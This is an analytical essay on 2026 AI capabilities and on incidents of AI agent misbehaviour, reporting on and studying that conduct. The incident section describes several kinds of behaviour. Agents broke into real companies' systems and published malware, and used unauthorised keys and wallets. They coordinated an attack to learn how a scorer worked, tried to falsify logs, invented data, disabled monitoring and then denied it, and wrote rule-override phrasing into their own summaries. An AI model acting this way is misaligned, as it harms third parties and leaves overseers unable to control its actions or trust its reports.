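Apart from the Elite challenges, of which there were only seven, people's predictions of difficulty were a poor guide to how well the AI systems did. Sol did about equally well at all three lower levels, and Astra solved more of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. This is a problem for forecasting dangerous capabilities by asking experts which tasks an AI system will manage next.

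Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with the browser result. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", and OpenAI gave Astra a lot of time and many subagents. The Critical rating also depends on a judgement about what counts as well protected, and a model already close to the threshold can move from High to Critical with a fairly small improvement.

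Astra's other abilities did not rise at the same rate. Its success at avoiding detection in Irregular's tests rose only from 51% to 52%. Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529 on a test of predicting whether variants of a gene-therapy virus would assemble properly. This pattern fits the view that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the result, since a laboratory has to make a virus to find out whether it assembles.

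### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

All these attacks exploit programmers' mistakes. But on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found previously unknown weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptographic methods used to secure the internet. Each company made its discovery independently while testing models it had not yet released.

Much cryptography relies on problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. Anyone can multiply 101 by 103 to get 10,403, but finding those two numbers from 10,403 takes longer. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the best published methods would take an ordinary computer longer than the age of the universe. Nobody has proved that a fast method can't exist, but cryptographers trust such problems because many clever people have looked for one and failed.

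A mathematical shortcut is therefore worse than an ordinary software flaw, which a programmer can fix in a single program. The shortcut affects every program that relies on the same mathematical problem, however carefully written, so people have to replace the encryption method everywhere. Someone who recorded encrypted messages years ago might also be able to read them now.

The companies say their findings are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards, which rely on different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. They plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that a few days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged those responsible for national security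 systems to speed up the same change.

This is the closest anyone has come to a dangerous capability that uses exotic means. An attack based on one of these weaknesses would depend on a fact that, as far as the public knows, no human had discovered. A security expert asked in 2025 how an AI system might read protected messages would have mentioned stolen passwords and careless programmers, and might have added a mathematical breakthrough, but only as a theoretical possibility.

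The shortcut still differs from the air conditioner in the 10th century. Cryptographers always knew that a shortcut might exist, so they kept looking for one. They could also test it by using it to break a code, whereas an engineer with the blueprint of an air conditioner but no electricity couldn't test the design. Because the companies are keeping their methods secret, outsiders can't tell whether the models had a new idea or, as in much of the year's AI mathematics, combined old ones in a way people had missed.

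The announcement also fits an unusual combination of exotic means and gradual arrival. AI systems had been producing surprising mathematics for months, and anyone who followed it had reason to wonder about encryption. But the companies are also withholding exactly when they made their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how much of that mathematics came before them.

### Persuasion

Persuasion tests need human participants, so there are fewer of them and no long series of comparable scores. But AI systems were already persuasive by 2024. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Those who then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo believed it about 20% less on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. The model did this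 by answering the evidence each person had given. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims and judged 127 true.

An AI system could therefore become very persuasive by doing more of what people do. A larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), supports this explanation. It tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. How developers trained and instructed a model mattered more than its size or whether it tailored its arguments to the individual. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. The most effective methods worked largely by getting the model to produce a lot of relevant information quickly, but they also made its claims less accurate.

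A human debater can remember a few dozen facts about a policy, while a language model can produce a relevant one in every sentence without running out. Some of these facts will be false, but false claims can also win arguments. This advantage doesn't depend on any insight into human minds that psychologists lack.

These results are some evidence against the idea that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 had discovered the hidden weaknesses in human psychology that Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to exploit. They are weaker evidence about today's stronger models, and much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could find, because the experiments mostly measured how well chatbots argue and were not designed to find new methods of persuasion. Searching for such methods would be slower than searching for new ways to hack software. A model can attempt a million attacks on copies of the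 same program, but a million attempts at persuasion need a great many people, and each attempt may change how a person responds to the next. A company whose chatbot already talks to millions of people every day could find enough people far more easily.

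## Incidents: what harmful conduct by AI agents has looked like

A man in Australia asked his AI assistant to book him into gym classes. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant found a flaw in the booking system and reserved places months further ahead than the gym normally allowed. When he later asked it to move him up a waiting list, it used another flaw to remove a stranger.

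The user set the goal, any gym employee could have understood the method, and the stranger lost a place only because they were in the way. The far more serious incidents of 2026 mostly share these features. Several of the worst happened during tests of hacking ability, when agents attacked real organisations instead of the targets their developers had built.

### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

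Four Claude models broke into real systems while looking for information hidden in a fictional company's network. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview. It decided to publish a malicious program on a public site where programmers download software. It spent most of its run trying to open an account there, and at one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number. The site removed the program in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely check new software. One of them leaked its login details, which Claude used to enter the company's database.

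Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a run in which Claude wrote early on that publishing the program on the real internet would be "NOT okay". Claude then decided that the internet was a simulation, partly because the date was 2026.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real and carried on, downloading users' data and deleting records. An unreleased research model lost contact with its target after the target shut down automatically. It then scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's systems, but stopped when it recognised that the company was real. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

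Nobody noticed these incidents at the time. Anthropic found the first three in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. Two of the three organisations had detected nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. The January incident turned up only in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

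In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so after only 1 in every 100 actions. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

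Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. Two other results are less reassuring. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that the operators would not read them, compared with 13% otherwise. Its written reasoning also led one of Anthropic's monitoring systems to classify the run as harmless. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the reasoning and about 50% when researchers removed it. A model can therefore mislead a monitor without any apparent plan to do so.

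The research model may have stopped by luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and a model that has justified continuing once may keep doing so.

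### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident that prompted Anthropic's review was much larger. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and reasoning for six days, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

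OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. The agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their logs and reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

At least 20% of the agents studied also expressed interest in falsifying their own logs, and about 7% succeeded in places, apparently only in small trials. When agents gave a reason, it was always to fool the scorer, not people. But people read the same logs, so an agent that learned to fool the scorer this way could mislead them too.

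OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating and that cheating had become more common as training went on. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gives a similar explanation in an essay quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In his account, a scoring program that fails to detect cheating rewards it, which makes the model more likely to cheat again.

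Smaller versions of this conduct had appeared two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent in training tried and failed to reach files that its task required. On 12 May, another agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and by the next day agents were finding such notes and adding their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission. An alert on 27 June led staff to the agents' messages, but the staff decided that they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI took the affected system offline on 5 July, after an outage, and resumed testing two days later.

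Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. OpenAI says it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the attack and told Hugging Face the next day. Martin (2026) writes in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that Hugging Face told OpenAI. In both accounts, the attack had been over for nearly a week by then.

### Other cases

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The table lists five, drawn from Forlini, Martin and IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026).

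| Task | What the agent did | Whom it affected or misled |
|---|---|---|
| A research question | Downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had refused it access | The website's owner |
| A test that required a payment | Paid from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it | The wallet's owner |
| Finding earnings figures for a California county | Used someone else's access key, still failed to get the figures and made them up | The key's owner and the user |
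| Listing large lakes, with a web citation | Found the right answer, then put its own file online so that it could cite it | The user |
| Training tasks that it continued from its own notes | Told itself in the notes to hide mistakes and invent missing data | The user |

In two of these cases, the agent questioned its own conduct before going ahead. The agent that used the wallet reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". This resembles the biased reasoning in Anthropic's incidents, and it suggests that recognising an ethical problem gives little protection if the agent can also argue the problem away.

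*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI described two cases on 20 October in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. Persistence could explain why an agent removed an obstacle, but it explains the denial less well.

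Other developers have had similar incidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed one of its models entered a real company's systems during a test. The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Google confirmed the same of its own AI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. The testers had deliberately connected it to the internet, so accidental internet access can't fully explain such conduct.

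Fewer detailed reports come from ordinary use. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) summarises complaints from several developers that the model deleted their work without permission. An AI generated the summary from press reports, so it is weak evidence of how often this happened.

### Goals, means and harm

Nearly all these agents were pursuing a task somebody had given them, but they weren't necessarily following instructions. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn told Scientific American that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to complete OpenAI's test. thezvi, writing about an OpenAI model that the company had temporarily withdrawn from internal use, says the most classic alignment failure of all is a system overriding its instructions because doing so helps it finish its task. Bostrom's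 machine, which takes planets apart to settle a question about prime numbers, fails in the same way.

Two cases fit this description less well. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which nobody had asked them to do. They were still working together to get passing scores, so this looks like an assigned goal that spread from individuals to a group. In the other case, an unreleased OpenAI model wrote instructions to disregard its constraints into 27 of its own summaries. It described itself as "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots." The phrase closely resembles the prompts that people write to make chatbots break their rules, so the model could have learned it from those, even though it sounds like a declaration of independence.

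The agents used ordinary methods. Claude got into companies' systems through weak passwords and other well-known weaknesses. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software flaws, but security experts could understand and repair them. The way the agents organised themselves was unusual. They divided up the work, recruited one another and settled disputes, and one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. It is a small example of the danger Karnofsky describes, in which AI systems become powerful through numbers and cooperation.

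The harm was a by-product in almost every case, and it often began with a task that the agent could not complete properly. Anthropic tested this by replaying the research model's run with one change, which let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model ended the task every time, within four turns of its target shutting down. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. Simple changes like these might have prevented much of the year's harm. But Transformer points out that AI companies run models internally without the usual guardrails, so safeguards on products are not enough.

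### Cases that stay hidden

OpenAI's disclosure rules prioritise new kinds of misbehaviour, important changes in known kinds, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. This is sensible for informing other researchers, but it makes the published cases useless for estimating how often misbehaviour happens. If 100 more agents invented figures for a user, OpenAI might have no reason to publish any of those incidents.

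The process is also "internal and voluntary", as the analyst Lian Jye Su says in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. When OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board, the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question and reported it in research publications.

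Companies that publish more about their models' misbehavior look worse in incident counts. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This difference doesn't mean that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

Even outside investigators depend on the companies. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate and could redact non-public information. The investigators had over 1,000 very long transcripts to examine, so they had to delegate much of the reading to AI, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

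Successful concealment distorts the evidence most. Suppose agents misbehave 1,000 times, 900 times openly and 100 times secretly. If developers find 90% of the open cases and 1% of the secret ones, they will find 810 open cases and one secret one. Someone who studied only those cases would conclude that agents hardly ever hide their misbehavior, although they tried to hide it 10% of the time.

### Small warnings, or the wrong systems

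People who expect gradual progress can point out that the incidents look much as they predicted. Agents misbehaved in limited ways, with familiar methods, before any of them could do catastrophic damage. The escalation from a single note in May to an attack by 700 agents in July was fast, but someone following it could have seen where it was going. Developers have also learned from the incidents, which Anthropic calls valuable "warning shots". In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while two newer models did so in 31% and 33%.

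Critics can reply that these were the wrong systems to learn from. A capable AI system with secret goals would behave well in tests and wait, so that its developers had no reason to retrain it. The agents that people catch are therefore mostly reckless or careless. Fixing their faults might do nothing about a system that waits, and could even teach models to hide, as Ofria's test did with his digital organisms.

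In its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), Anthropic argued that its earlier models could not have reliably hidden dangerous goals, so the lack of warning signs was evidence that they had none. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a larger advance than previous models. It also accepted that a model might do nothing noticeable for months because it had decided it could not risk getting caught. But it thought a model no more capable than Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to do this without intermediate failures appearing first.

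When Anthropic published this, its files already contained evidence of the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, but nobody there had noticed it. The break-in showed no sign of secret goals, so it doesn't refute the argument. But it does show that a lack of known warnings can mean that nobody has looked in the right place.

First impressions of an incident have also been too reassuring. In July, the researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that the Hugging Face attack showed no sign of scheming or of trying to mislead users. A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported the attempts to falsify logs. These were aimed at the scorer, so Ó hÉigeartaigh may still have been right about users, but the agents could clearly plan a deception.

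If concealment develops gradually, developers should catch models making clumsy attempts to deceive people before any model does it well. The notes about hiding mistakes from users and the false denial about monitoring may be early examples, which slightly favours the gradual reading. The critics' reading would be much stronger if a new detection method revealed that a model with a clean record had deceived its developers for months, and the same method found no clumsier attempts by earlier models.

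Developers don't have to wait for that to happen. They could secretly train some models to hide a goal and count how many the investigators catch. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden goal, and investigators never raise false alarms. If they catch 90% of such models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If they catch only 20%, the chance is still about 8%. Repeating the exercise with stronger models would show whether a clean result was becoming less informative.

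Another experiment could test whether these agents simply learned to cheat. The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to remove particular parts of a model's training data and see whether the misbehaviour disappears. Anthropic has done roughly the reverse by training a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flawed scores. This version attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did so. That is good evidence that rewarding cheating in training can produce such attacks, but much weaker evidence about a model that is never seen to cheat.
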